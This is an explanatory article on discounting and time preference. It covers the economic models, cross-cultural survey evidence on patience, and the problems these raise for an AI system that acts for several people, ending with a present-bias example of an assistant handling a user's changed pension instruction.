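# Disagreement about time preference and how an AI acting for many people should settle it

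## What it means to discount the future

Discounting means giving a cost or benefit less weight the later it arrives. Households do it when they borrow to buy something now, and governments do it when they decide whether a sea wall that will protect a town in 2080 is worth paying for today. Designers of AI systems that learn from rewards do it by writing a number into the objective the system learns to maximise.

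The discount rate is the percentage by which the weight given to something falls for each year it is in the future. The discount factor is the weight a benefit has after a given delay, relative to the same benefit now. *Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves 2017) defines the discount factor for a future date as the value of k at which it stops being worthwhile for society to give up k units today to gain 1 unit at that date. Multiplying a future benefit by its discount factor gives its present value, the amount now that counts for exactly as much.

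Suppose Ines discounts at 1% a year and Karl at 5%, with continuous compounding, so the weight on a future benefit shrinks smoothly and not in yearly steps. This weight, called the discount factor, is e^(−rate × years). A benefit of 1,000 units in 100 years has a present value of 1,000 × e^(−1), or about 368, for Ines and 1,000 × e^(−5), or about 6.7, for Karl.

| Delay before 1,000 units arrive | Present value for Ines (1%) | Present value for Karl (5%) |
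|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 990 | 951 |
| 10 years | 905 | 607 |
| 30 years | 741 | 223 |
| 100 years | 368 | 6.7 |
| 200 years | 135 | 0.05 |

Ines and Karl hardly disagree over a year, but over a century the same difference of four percentage points makes Ines's valuation 55 times Karl's, because discounting compounds like interest. (Discounting in yearly steps would change the century figures only slightly, to 370 and 7.6.) Gaps of this size occur in practice. Greaves traces the dispute between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus over climate spending almost entirely to their discount rates, 1.4% and 5%. Official rates vary even more. In *The Future, Now*, Groom, Drupp and colleagues (2022) collected the rates that public bodies use to appraise projects and found 1% in Germany, 3.5% in the United Kingdom, 10% in Mexico and 12% at the Inter-American Development Bank.

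### Discounting wellbeing and discounting goods

Two people can discount the future at the same rate for different reasons. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) uses "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including doubt about whether it will happen and the chance that tastes will change. It uses "time preference" only for the preference for having utility (the economist's measure of wellbeing) sooner.

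Pure time preference means caring less about wellbeing only because it comes later, not because of risk, wealth or uncertainty. Its rate is written as δ. Suppose a doctor can spare a patient an hour of pain this year or an identical hour in ten years, and the patient is certain to be alive then and no different in any relevant way. A patient who still prefers the relief this year has a positive δ.

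The consumption discount rate, r, applies to future goods or money. It also reflects people's future wealth. Someone with no pure time preference can still value $100 in 2080 less than $100 today, because people in 2080 will probably be richer and will get less out of it. The Ramsey equation relates r to the rate of pure time preference, δ. It is named after Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who published a theory of saving in 1928 and thought δ should be zero.

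Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, a preprint of the same survey, derives the equation from the problem of a planner who adds up wellbeing over time. At each date t there are N(t) people, each consuming an amount c(t). A function u turns consumption into wellbeing, and Δ(t) is the weight that the planner puts on wellbeing at that date. The total to maximise is

V = ∫ Δ(t) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt.

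One more unit of goods at date t, shared among the people then alive, adds Δ(t) · u′(c(t)) to this total, where u′ is the extra wellbeing that a little extra consumption brings. Dividing by the same quantity for today gives the discount factor for goods:

R(t) = Δ(t) · u′(c(t)) / [Δ(0) · u′(c(0))].

The rate at which R falls is the sum of the rates at which its two ingredients fall. The weight Δ falls at the rate δ. The other ingredient, u′, falls because people get richer: consumption grows at g per cent a year, and each 1% of growth lowers u′ by η per cent. (In symbols, η = −c·u″/u′.) Hence

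r = δ + ηg.

A project that costs goods now and yields goods later raises the planner's total only if its rate of return exceeds r.

If consumption grows at 2% a year, people are about twice as rich after 35 years. An extra unit of goods is then worth half as much to them as to people today if η is 1, a quarter as much if η is 2, and the same if η is 0. A δ of 1% by itself cuts the weight on wellbeing 35 years away to about 0.70. With η at 1, the weight on goods at that date is 0.70 × 0.50, or 0.35, and r is 1 + 1 × 2 = 3%. Groom and colleagues call the second term, ηg, the wealth effect. It is negative if people expect to grow poorer. If they expect to do so by 1% a year, and δ is 0 and η is 1, then r is −1% and later goods count for more than present ones.

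A high r is therefore poor evidence of indifference to the future. A planner with δ = 0, η = 2 and g = 2% discounts goods at 4%, more steeply than the planner in the last paragraph, even though only the latter gives later wellbeing less weight.

The equation also leaves out uncertainty about growth, which gives a cautious planner a reason to save. An extended version subtracts ½η(η + 1)σ², where σ measures how much growth varies. Groom and colleagues put this correction at under a tenth of a percentage point when σ is 3% and η is 1, which is why official guidance mostly ignores it. A small chance of economic disaster could make it much larger. Some governments use the return on the private investment that public spending displaces instead of the equation.

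Karl's 5% could likewise be pure impatience, or it could come from a δ of zero and a belief in fast growth. To keep the example simple, suppose that both people are discounting wellbeing and agree about risk and growth, so their 1% and 5% are rates of pure time preference.

### Constant rates, declining rates and broken plans

So far each person has had one discount rate for all delays. That assumption comes from a model Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, in which a person values a plan by multiplying the utility of each period by a discount factor and adding up the results. The factor for a period k years away is 1/(1 + δ)^k, where δ is the person's discount rate. Frederick and colleagues recount that earlier economists had explained patience by many motives, including self-restraint, concern for heirs and weakness of imagination, and that Samuelson's model combined them all into a single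 number. Samuelson called the assumption that people behave this way "completely arbitrary", but economists adopted it anyway, largely because it was simple and resembled compound interest.

This is exponential discounting: the weight falls by the same percentage in every period. Two other forms matter here.

Under hyperbolic discounting, the discount rate declines with delay. A common version sets the weight at 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay and k sets the steepness. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) works out the case where k = 1, in which the first step of delay halves the weight and the tenth multiplies it by 10/11. People's stated preferences often follow this pattern. In an experiment by Richard Thaler, the median respondent wanted $20 in a month, $50 in a year or $100 in ten years instead of $15 now, which implies yearly rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. The evidence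 is weaker for long delays. When Frederick and colleagues plotted the rates from many studies against the delays involved, the decline disappeared once they left out studies with delays of a year or less.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting differs from exponential discounting only in the step from the present to the next period. The present has a weight of 1, and a period k steps away has a weight of β·d^k, where d is an ordinary one-step discount factor and β is an extra factor, below 1, that reduces the weight of everything after the present. (Economists usually write δ for d, which invites confusion with the rate of pure time preference.) The factor β directly represents present bias, the extra weight on the immediate present that makes people reverse plans when the moment comes.

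A choice between $100 and $110 a day later shows the difference. The table lists each reward's value today, first when the $100 is available immediately and then when both rewards are a month away.

| Form of discounting | $100 now or $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 5% lost per day | 100 or **104.5** | 21.5 or **22.4** |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 per day | **100** or 91.7 | 14.3 or **15.3** |
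| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, d = 0.999 | **100** or 76.9 | 67.9 or **74.6** |

The exponential discounter waits for the $110 in both cases. The other two plan to wait when the rewards are a month away, but would take the $100 if they could have it immediately. After thirty days they can, and if they still prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, they will abandon their plan without having learned anything new.

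Under exponential discounting at a constant rate δ, the weight at delay t + s divided by the weight at delay t is e^(−δs), which does not depend on t. As the two dates approach, both weights grow in the same proportion, so the ranking of outcomes on those dates cannot flip. For any other discount function, the ratio depends on t. The economist Robert Strotz concluded in the 1950s that a person who discounts in any other way, and carries the same discount function forward from day to day, will make plans that their later preferences overturn. An exponential discounter can still be impatient, as Karl is, who gives almost no weight to the next century but will never reverse a plan.

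Time consistency is the property that a plan chosen today is still preferred when its later steps fall due. It is often confused with stationarity, the property that the ranking of two dated outcomes does not change when both are delayed equally. Stationarity concerns rankings made on a single day, while time consistency compares rankings made on different days. The hyperbolic row of the table violates stationarity. A third property, time invariance, connects the two. It holds when a person ranks "X in a week or Y in two weeks" the same way whatever today's date is. Millner and Heal (2018) point out that stationarity and time invariance together guarantee time consistency, but that time consistency does not require time invariance.

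Stationarity and time consistency can each fail without the other. Suppose someone discounts at 5% a year today and will discount at 15% a year from next January. On each date the rate is the same for all delays, so the rankings are stationary. Yet today this person plans to pass up $100 next January for $110 a year later, because at 5% the $110 is worth about $104.80 that January. When January comes, they will take the $100, because at 15% the $110 is worth only about $95.70. Conversely, a person may want champagne on New Year's Eve and on no other night, and may want it just as much when the evening arrives. Those wishes are consistent over time but not stationary. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz concludes from cases of this kind that stationarity has no appeal of its own as a standard of rationality.

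In laboratory experiments, too, people can have one of these properties without another. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) measured each property separately. At least half of the subjects were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices, and about half of the inconsistent subjects had stationary preferences. Present bias is therefore probably not the main reason people change their plans.

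### One system, several principals

A principal is a person on whose behalf an AI system or other agent acts. Many systems have more than one. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that serves Alice and her husband Bob. Pitis sees no reason to assume that the couple discount the future in the same way. There is also no reason to assume this of the thousands of principals served by a system that runs a town's reservoir or a pension fund.

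In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take, discounting is part of the objective. The system looks for the behaviour that maximises the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

where R₁ is the reward after the next step, R₂ the reward after the step following it, and γ a discount factor for one step of delay. This is exponential discounting again. If a step lasts a year, Ines's 1% corresponds to a γ of 0.990 and Karl's 5% to a γ of 0.951. If a step lasts a second, a γ of 0.99 leaves a reward ten minutes away with about a quarter of one per cent of its weight.

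The discount factor γ does more than express patience. Moghimi and colleagues explain that it also represents the chance that a task ends early, and that discounting steadies training, which can become slow and unstable as γ approaches 1. Engineers therefore often tune γ like any other setting, and seldom ask people how patient they are. Whatever the reason for choosing it, γ affects decisions in the same way, so a system with yearly steps and a γ of 0.951 will treat the next century as Karl would, even if nobody intended that.

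Suppose one system manages a reservoir for both Ines and Karl. It can release water for a shared benefit of 100 units today, or store it for a shared benefit of 1,000 units in 100 years. Ines values the later benefit as much as 368 units today, so she wants to store the water. Karl values it as much as 6.7 units today, so he wants to release it. The system cannot satisfy both of them because there is only one reservoir.

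The system needs an aggregation rule, which turns many people's preferences into one ranking for the group. One requirement on such a rule is the Pareto principle, under which the group must prefer one option to another whenever every member does. If today's benefit were only 5 units, both people would store the water, and if it were 500, both would release it, so the principle determines the choice in either case. For any benefit between 6.7 and 368 units, they disagree and the principle doesn't determine the choice. Pitis mostly works with a weaker requirement, Pareto indifference, under which the group must be indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The weaker requirement allows the rule to count a principal's preference negatively if that principal is a sociopath.

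When its principals' rates differ, such a system could try to be fair by averaging, but there is more than one way to average, and here two of them give opposite answers. The average of the two present values is about 187, which is more than 100, so the system should store the water. The average of the two rates is 3%, at which 1,000 units in a century are worth about 50, which is less than 100, so the system should release the water.

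## How much people and cultures differ in measured patience

Ines and Karl are fictional, and their gap of four percentage points is modest compared with the gaps between real people. Most of what economists know about the real gaps comes from asking people whether they would take a sum of money now or a larger sum later.

Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, put such questions to people in 61 countries that together hold about three-quarters of the world's population, and analysed 13,629 sets of answers. Each participant first chose, in local currency, between about a tenth of the local average monthly household income now and 10% more than that in a year. In the United States, the choice was $500 or $550. If participants took the money now, the later sum rose to $600 and then to $750. If they chose to wait, it fell to $510 and then to $505.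 The researchers repeated the questions with money to be paid instead of received, and again with gains worth a full month's income.

The answers locate a person's indifference point, the later sum at which they switch from taking the money now to waiting. Most earlier international studies stopped there, and found that people in poorer countries discount more steeply. Ruggeri and colleagues objected that an indifference point shows only how large a reward someone wants for waiting. Two people can want the same reward although only one of them changes their mind when both dates move back by a year. The researchers therefore added questions, built around each participant's own indifference point, to look for five anomalies, which are patterns of choice that a single discount rate cannot explain:

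- **Absolute magnitude:** taking $500 now over $550 in a year, but waiting a year for $5,500 when the alternative is $5,000 now.
- **Gain–loss asymmetry:** taking $500 now over $550 in a year, but also choosing to pay $500 now over paying $550 in a year.
- **Delay–speedup asymmetry:** refusing to wait a year for an extra $50, but also refusing to give up $50 to get the money a year sooner.
- **Present bias:** taking $500 now over $550 in a year, but preferring $550 in two years to $500 in one.
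- **Subadditivity:** discounting more over two separate periods of 12 months than over the same 24 months taken whole.

(The present-bias item is really a test of stationarity, since participants made all their choices on one day.)

Of the participants, 54% showed at least one anomaly, and a third showed several. Gain–loss asymmetry was the most common, at 40%, and subadditivity the least common, at 11%. All five appeared in every country, and a participant's country explained only 2% to 8% of the variation in any of them, so the anomalies were not peculiar to poorer people.

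People varied more in how strongly they discounted. Ruggeri and colleagues gave each participant a score from 0, for someone who always waits for gains and pays early, to 19, for someone who always does the opposite. National averages ran from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. People in poorer countries took early money more often. But within countries, the distance between a person's income and the local median did not predict their score. People with more savings and other assets were more willing to wait, except for the very wealthiest. People with more debt were also somewhat more patient, which is harder to explain.

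Discounting was also stronger in more unequal countries, and much stronger under very high inflation. Some of the inflation effect is arithmetic. If prices rise by 50% a year, 550 units received in a year buy what about 367 buy today, and even the most generous offer in the questionnaire, 150% of the original sum, only breaks even. But people who were only adjusting for inflation would also put off payments, because those shrink in real terms too, and in countries with hyperinflation the extreme discounting appeared only for gains. High inflation also went with fewer anomalies of most kinds, probably because people who always take the money now have little chance to contradict themselves. In Columbia Mailman School's *Economic Inequality and Instability Impacts Long-Term Decision-Making Around the World*, Ruggeri says that wealthy people in unstable, unequal economies are also more likely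 to choose the near term.

These country averages need some caution, partly because the choices were hypothetical. The team recruited through news sites, online discussions, local organisations and personal contacts, so participants were younger, better educated and somewhat richer than their compatriots. It discarded nearly half of the original 25,877 responses for failed attention checks, haste and similar faults. Participants received a fee only in Japan, the most patient country in the study.

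### The spread between countries and within them

The Global Preference Survey, described in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018), had much better samples. The polling company Gallup interviewed about 80,000 people in 76 countries in 2012, using a representative sample in each country, typically of 1,000 people. Each respondent made five hypothetical choices between a payment today and a larger one in 12 months. The later amount went up or down depending on each answer, so the five choices sorted people into 32 levels of patience. Interviewers asked respondents to assume no inflation. Respondents also rated, on an 11-point scale, how willing they were to give up something today to benefit more later. The choices make up 71% of a person's patience score and the self-rating makes up the rest. These weights best predicted what German students did when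 real money was at stake.

Falk and colleagues report patience in standard deviations, a measure of how far people typically lie from the average. The United States, Canada and Australia are 0.73 standard deviations above the world mean, and Western Europe is 0.49 above it. South and East Asia as a whole is at the mean, though China, Japan and South Korea are more patient than their neighbours. Eastern Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, sub-Saharan Africa and South America are between 0.12 and 0.21 below the mean. 83% of all possible pairs of countries differ significantly in patience, so most of the differences are unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

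Only 13.5% of the variation in patience is between countries, and the rest is between people in the same country. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread everywhere, a randomly chosen South American will be more patient than a randomly chosen West European about three times in ten.

Part of the variation within countries is noise. A respondent who is tired or mishears an amount gets a score that misstates their patience, but such errors mostly cancel in an average of 1,000 people. Dividing the share of variation that lies between countries by the fraction of the total variation that is not noise corrects for this. When the same people answer questions like these twice, their two answers usually correlate at 0.5 to 0.6, which would raise the share between countries to between 23% and 27%. A correlation of only 0.33 would raise it to about 41%. Falk and colleagues are confident that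 the true share is no more than half. Ruggeri and colleagues, who used a different questionnaire and recruited people differently, estimate that no more than 20% of the variation in their scores lies between countries.

On the uncorrected figures, the typical gap in patience between two people from the same country is 93% as large as the gap between two people from anywhere in the sample. If differences between countries truly account for 25% of the variance, it is still 87% as large. An AI system acting for many people therefore cannot learn much about their patience from their nationalities, and it cannot expect them to agree just because they live in the same town.

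Other personal traits explain a little of the variation in patience. Women were less patient than men, but only by about 0.06 standard deviations, and in a third of countries they were at least as patient. People who considered themselves good at maths were more patient almost everywhere. In the mostly rich countries of the OECD, patience peaked in middle age, while elsewhere it fell steadily with age. Someone one standard deviation more patient than a compatriot was about four percentage points more likely to have saved in the previous year. Overall, 27% of people had saved.

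In *How time preferences differ*, Wang, Rieger and Hens (2016) surveyed students in 53 countries and found hyperbolic discounting in every country. They also found that people differ more over short delays than over long ones. This doesn't show that people would agree about a sea wall, because Ines and Karl also hardly disagree over a delay of one year. There is little evidence on delays of decades. The Global Preference Survey used a delay of one year, and Ruggeri and colleagues used delays of two years at most.

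All three surveys measure what people say they would do. In *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*, Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the questions in the Global Preference Survey predict choices with real payments outside Germany. They brought 1,932 students into laboratories in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States. Each student made two lists of 25 choices between money today and more money in 12 months. The later payments were adjusted for inflation and guaranteed by the laboratory. The same students answered the survey questions a week before or after.

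The hypothetical choices predicted the real ones best in every country. Self-ratings also predicted them, but less well, and a statistical analysis of all the answers grouped the self-ratings separately from the real and hypothetical choices. Real choices were more closely related to differences between countries, such as development and corruption, while survey answers were more closely related to differences between individuals, such as whether they smoked or invested. Kosfeld and colleagues conclude that self-ratings and real choices capture different aspects of patience and that one can't easily replace the other. This is a limited problem for the Global Preference Survey, because its patience score is based mostly on hypothetical choices.

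In *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences*, Becker, Borner and colleagues (2026) compared the main international data sets and combined them into one. They found broadly similar patterns across the world and some systematic differences between measurement methods. According to *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a summary by the research network that published the paper, the combined data cover 116 countries, and country rankings are stable as long as the samples are representative. Five of the six authors also created the Global Preference Survey, so their comparison is not a fully independent check.

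### Choices with real money

The best-known evidence from choices about large sums of real money comes from the US armed forces. While shrinking in the early 1990s, they offered more than 65,000 departing members either a lump sum or an annuity (a series of regular payments). In *The Personal Discount Rate*, Pleeter and Warner (2001) used those choices to estimate how strongly each person discounted future payments.

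The method relies on a break-even rate, the discount rate at which both offers have the same present value. Suppose someone can have $50,000 today or $10,000 at the end of each of the next 12 years. At a discount rate of about 17%, the payments are worth $50,000 now. Someone whose own rate is lower should take the payments, and someone whose rate is higher should take the cash. These amounts are made up, but the break-even rates in the real programme exceeded 17%. Most of the departing members took the lump sum, which saved the government $1.7 billion. Pleeter and Warner estimated that individual rates ranged from 0 to over 30% and varied with education, age, race, sex, number of dependants and scores on ability tests.

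So discount rates vary widely even when the choices are real and the sums are large. The level of the rates is less certain, because a person who needs cash and cannot borrow cheaply will take the lump sum however patient they are. A later military pension scheme, REDUX, gives another reason for doubt. It let personnel in their fifteenth year of service take $30,000 at once in return for a smaller pension. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US government, reports that these choices implied much lower discount rates, and argues that they better predict how people will choose between a pension and a lump sum at retirement. People who retire by choice have years of warning, unlike many of those who left during the cuts.

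In a review of both studies, the Institute for Defense Analyses gives average inflation-adjusted discount rates of about 5.7% for REDUX and about 12% for the earlier programme. At 5.7%, a benefit 30 years away keeps 19% of its weight, and at 12% it keeps 3%, a sixfold difference. Both groups came from the same armed forces and were choosing with their own money, so we can't safely attribute all of the difference to patience.

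### Crops, grammar and other cultural explanations

Researchers have proposed several deep causes for the differences between countries. Falk and colleagues tested some of them against their national averages. In the table, a correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relation, and 0 means none.

| Characteristic of a country | Correlation with average patience |
|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.65 |
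| Main language does not let speakers drop pronouns | 0.57 |
| Distance from the equator | 0.48 |
| Share of Protestants | 0.45 |
| Main language allows the present tense for future events | 0.32 |
| Suitability of ancestral land for crops | 0.11 |
| Strength of family ties | −0.57 |

The economists Oded Galor and Ömer Özak proposed in 2016 that farming shaped patience. Where crops gave a high return, people who planted and waited for the harvest did well, and over many generations their habits spread. As evidence, they showed that countries with better land for crops score higher on "long-term orientation", an index by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. But the index is a rough proxy for patience. Its data came mainly from IBM employees, and its questions cover thrift and persistence but also doing favours for friends and pride in one's country. Eastern Europe and Asia look considerably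 more patient on it than in the Global Preference Survey, and Western Europe looks less patient. When patience is measured with the survey instead, the link to crops almost disappears (0.11 in the table).

The farming hypothesis still has some support. *The Cultural Geography of Choice* lists pre-industrial crop yields and a stable climate among the ancestral conditions that shaped preferences in the larger 2026 data set. It also reports that populations differ more in patience the longer ago they split from a common ancestor. This pattern fits the idea that parents and communities pass patience on, but many causes other than crops could also explain it.

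Another hypothesis is that grammar affects patience. A Japanese speaker can say the equivalent of "tomorrow, I go shopping", using the same verb form as for today, while English speakers usually need "will" or "going to". The economist Keith Chen argued in 2013 that a language which separates the future from the present makes the future feel further off, so its speakers save less. Falk and colleagues found the predicted correlation between countries, and also within countries among people whom Gallup had interviewed in different languages.

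Within countries, people whose language allows the present tense for the future were also more trusting, more altruistic and more inclined to return favours, and it is hard to see why the future tense should affect any of those traits. The rule about pronouns predicts patience better than the future tense does, although the theory behind it was about concern for other people, not waiting. A likelier explanation for at least part of the pattern is that communities inherit their language and customs together. If so, the 68 countries in the table are not independent tests of the hypothesis, since neighbours and former colonies often share both. Experiments could settle whether grammar itself has an effect, but Yamamoto, McDonald and Read (2025), in *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?*, judge that the experimental results so far are less clear than the correlations.

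Yamamoto and colleagues compared Japan and the United States. In their first experiment, 701 Japanese and 768 American participants chose between goods available today and goods available in 60 days, with various sums of money added to one side. The goods were a Parker pen and a box of Godiva chocolates. The sum that makes someone indifferent measures how much they mind the delay. Americans needed $5.53 on average to accept the same item 60 days later, and Japanese participants needed ¥283, or about $2.83. Participants also answered 27 questions about money now or later, and the researchers fitted the answers with the hyperbolic formula from the previous section. The average k was 0.038 per day in the United States and 0.009 in Japan. At those values, a reward loses half its worth after 26 days in the United States and 111 days in Japan.

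The researchers also asked whether people would take a month's income today or twice as much in a year. About 69% of the Japanese participants would wait, compared with 42% of the Americans. Taken at face value, most of the Americans had a discount rate above 100% a year, far higher than any rate the military pension choices implied.

Japan looks unusually patient in both this study and the one by Ruggeri and colleagues, but not in the Global Preference Survey, where the ten most patient countries are all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world. The two samples in the 2025 comparison also came from different online platforms, and the Japanese participants were on average five years older. One proposed explanation is that Japan's collectivist culture encourages people to take a long view, but across the countries in the Global Preference Survey, individualism is associated with more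 patience, more strongly than any other variable in the table.

National differences in patience may be shrinking. Kotschy and Sunde (2023) found that preferences, including patience, are more alike across countries among people born more recently. They link this partly to the conditions in which people grew up, which suggests that these differences can fade within a few generations.

Yamamoto and colleagues compared Japan and the United States mainly to test how far patience depends on what is on offer. When the two options were different goods, such as a pen today or chocolates in 60 days, participants minded the delay less than when both were pens or both were chocolates. The researchers think that a difference between the goods draws attention away from the difference in time. In the first experiment, offering different goods lowered the required compensation by about $2.08 across the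 two countries combined, roughly three-quarters of the gap between Americans and Japanese. In a second experiment, in which 414 people each faced both kinds of choice, the reduction was only $0.79, less than a third of the national gap.

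## Whether a measured difference is a difference in values

A designer could build results like these straight into a system that acts for many people, giving each person the discount rate that their own answers imply. The reasoning behind such a design has four steps:

1. People choose differently between sooner and later sums of money.
2. Their choices show that they have different rates of pure time preference.
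3. Those rates express what they value.
4. A system acting for them should therefore respect the rates.

The surveys establish the first step. Most of the evidence against the argument concerns the second step, because choices about money depend on many things besides pure time preference.

### What choices about money measure

A measured difference in time preference may not be a difference in values, partly because people can borrow. Someone who can borrow at 6% should take $550 in a year over $500 now, however impatient they are. They can borrow $500, spend it today, repay $530 out of the later payment and keep $20. If everyone reasoned this way and faced the same interest rate, they would all give the same answers, which would reflect only that rate.

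Questions about money can hide a real difference in patience as well as suggest a false one. Dean and Sautmann (2020), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, show that a real difference can be hidden even if nobody borrows against the payment on offer. In their example, two people each earn 3 units this year and 3 next year, and can borrow or save at zero interest. An extra unit in a given year is worth 1/c to someone who already consumes c units that year. The first person gives next year's wellbeing full weight and consumes 3 units in each year, so a small extra payment is worth 1/3 per unit in either year. The second gives next year's wellbeing half weight, and so borrows a unit and consumes 4 this year and 2 next year. For this person, a small extra payment is worth 1/4 per unit now, and next year it is worth half of 1/2, which is also 1/4. Both people are therefore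 indifferent between a small sum now and the same sum next year, although the second is less patient.

Many people cannot borrow cheaply, and someone with rent due tomorrow has good reason to take a smaller sum today. Comparing people who are short of cash with people who aren't will not show how much the shortage affects their choices, because impatient people save less and so run short more often. *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making* (Carvalho, Meier and Wang, 2016) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 3,821 Americans with household incomes of $40,000 or less to be surveyed shortly before or shortly after payday. Those surveyed before payday typically had about a third less in their bank accounts.

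About 1,060 of the participants divided $500 between an earlier and a later payment, with interest on whatever they left until later. The earlier payment was due that day in some choices and four weeks later in others. Making it immediate raised the amount taken early by $10.60 more in the before-payday group than in the after-payday group, which looks like present bias. The before-payday group did not discount more steeply in general, and the estimates rule out a gap of more than about one percentage point a year.

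The same people also chose between completing a shorter questionnaire within 5 days and a 30-minute one within 35 days, and later faced the same choice with both deadlines 85 days further off. Being short of cash is no reason to postpone a questionnaire, and the two groups chose alike. Carvalho and colleagues conclude that lack of cash, not a change in time preference, probably explains the result for money. Their experiment tested only a shortage that people knew would end within days, and longer poverty may have a larger effect. *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates* raises the possibility that poverty makes people choose less patiently, which would help to keep them poor. If so, a system that simply respected their discount rates could make the problem worse.

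Dean and Sautmann looked for the same effect among 1,013 households in Bamako, the capital of Mali. In each of three weeks, the head of the household chose between 300 CFA francs (about $0.60) in a week and various amounts immediately, and the researchers paid out one of the choices. On average, people would take about 156 francs now over 300 a week later. Hardly anyone can care only half as much about their wellbeing next week as today, so something else must explain most of this preference.

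Household finances explain some of the variation in people's answers. People chose more patiently in weeks when the household received money whose timing it could not control, such as rent or a loan repayment. They chose less patiently after an illness, a theft or damage to their property. These effects were modest. An extra $100, well above an average week's income, shifted the answers by about 0.28 standard deviations. The same people's answers in different weeks correlated at about 0.7, so some differences between people lasted. Those could be differences in patience or in how easily each household could save and borrow.

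### Other reasons to want the money now

Someone with no pure time preference can still have a high discount rate because they might die. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers a person who cares only about their own consumption and faces a yearly risk m of dying and M of human extinction. The weight on this person's future consumption is multiplied by (1 − m)(1 − M) each year. If m is 5% and M is negligible, an elderly person with a δ of zero discounts at about 5%, just as Karl does. If a person cares as much about their descendants as about themselves, and the family's size stays constant, only the extinction risk reduces the weight on future consumption.

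Expected income can have a similar effect, through the wealth effect in the Ramsey equation. A medical student and a retired teacher with the same δ could give very different answers for this reason alone.

Even without any growth in income, a second dollar may bring less satisfaction than the first. Suppose someone is indifferent between $100 now and $144 in a year, and gets satisfaction equal to the square root of the amount. Their discount rate for money is 44%, but their satisfaction rises only from 10 to 12, so their discount rate for satisfaction is 20%. In their 2002 review, Frederick and colleagues found only one study that had measured this effect and corrected for it, and the corrected rates were much lower.

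Distrust also affects these choices, because a promise of money next year may fail. Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma offered one group 100 Dutch florins immediately or 110 in a month, and 82% took the immediate sum. When each sum had only a 50% chance of being paid, just 39% of another group chose the immediate option. Much of the appeal of the immediate money apparently lay in its certainty. Ruggeri and colleagues likewise suggest that people in unstable economies choose early money because the future there is uncertain.

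Other answers come from poor arithmetic or a rule of thumb. Frederick and colleagues report that when researchers ask what sum in n years would equal $100 today, a very common answer is $100 times n. This rule implies a yearly rate of 41% over two years, 26% over ten and 12% over thirty. The falling rate looks like hyperbolic discounting, but it may have nothing to do with how much the person cares about any of those years. Earlier questions also affect answers. People are more likely to wait for $120 if they were first offered $103 for waiting than if they were first offered $140. In Mali, people who could not read gave contradictory answers 15.4% of the time, compared with 8.7% for those who could.

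One older study had several of these problems. Its respondents imagined that a "financially solid" institute owed them money but was temporarily short of funds, and then named the later sum that would make up for the delay. They had also lived through three-digit inflation. Their answers implied discount rates of 9% to 60% a year. Frederick and colleagues think distrust, inflation and similar factors may fully explain these rates, leaving no pure time preference.

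If such factors affected everyone equally, they would make people look more impatient but would not create differences between them. But they vary a great deal. In a study of air-conditioner purchases, households with incomes under $10,000 discounted future electricity savings at 39%, compared with 8.9% for households earning $25,000 to $35,000. A later study of a hypothetical energy-saving device found no effect of income. In the military pay-offs described in the previous section, anyone who took the annuity had to stay connected to the military in a kind of reserve role, as Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016) point out in *Measuring Time Preferences*. Someone who took the lump sum may have done so because they wanted to leave.

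People's answers to questions about money only weakly predict how they save, borrow and look after their health. If the questions measured a general trait well, the answers should predict this behaviour better. In almost every study that Cohen and colleagues reviewed, measures of time preference explained less than 5% of the differences between people in such behaviour. They expect better methods to raise this figure, but not by much, because so many other things affect the behaviour.

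### Present bias and the choice between two selves

Even if a system could correct for all of this and learn a person's true rate of time preference, the rate might not express the person's values, because people can have preferences they would rather not have. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people form their preferences from their values and reasons. If so, a choice is evidence of what someone values, but it can be poor evidence.

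Present bias is the clearest case, and lack of cash cannot explain all of it. In the payday experiment, both groups were less willing to do the shorter questionnaire first when it was due within 5 days than when it was due within 90. Their choices implied a monthly discount rate 9 percentage points higher for the 5-day deadline.

Kuchler and Pagel report in *Sticking To Your Plan* that the average American household with credit card debt carries over almost $13,000 from month to month, typically at interest rates well above 10%. Many economists find this hard to explain without present bias, particularly because households also build up retirement savings. Cohen and colleagues describe a model that fits such behaviour with a β of 0.50 and a yearly d of 0.96. At those values, a benefit next year has 48% of the weight of the same benefit now, but each further year of delay reduces its weight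 by only another 4%. No single discount rate describes a person who is so much more impatient about delaying a benefit from today than about later delays.

An assistant acting for such a person has to decide which preference to serve. Suppose Mara tells her assistant in January to put $200 a month into her pension, and in June tells it to send that month's money to her current account instead.

The case for keeping to the plan is that Mara would agree with it at almost any other time. In January she wanted the June payment to go into the pension, and in July she will probably wish that it had. She wants to spend the money only in June, when it is within reach. If she foresaw this, she may have asked the assistant to ignore her. Dykstra notes that, other things being equal, people who do not expect to be impatient have no reason to want their money locked away. A request for a lock is therefore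 good evidence that someone distrusts their own later choices.

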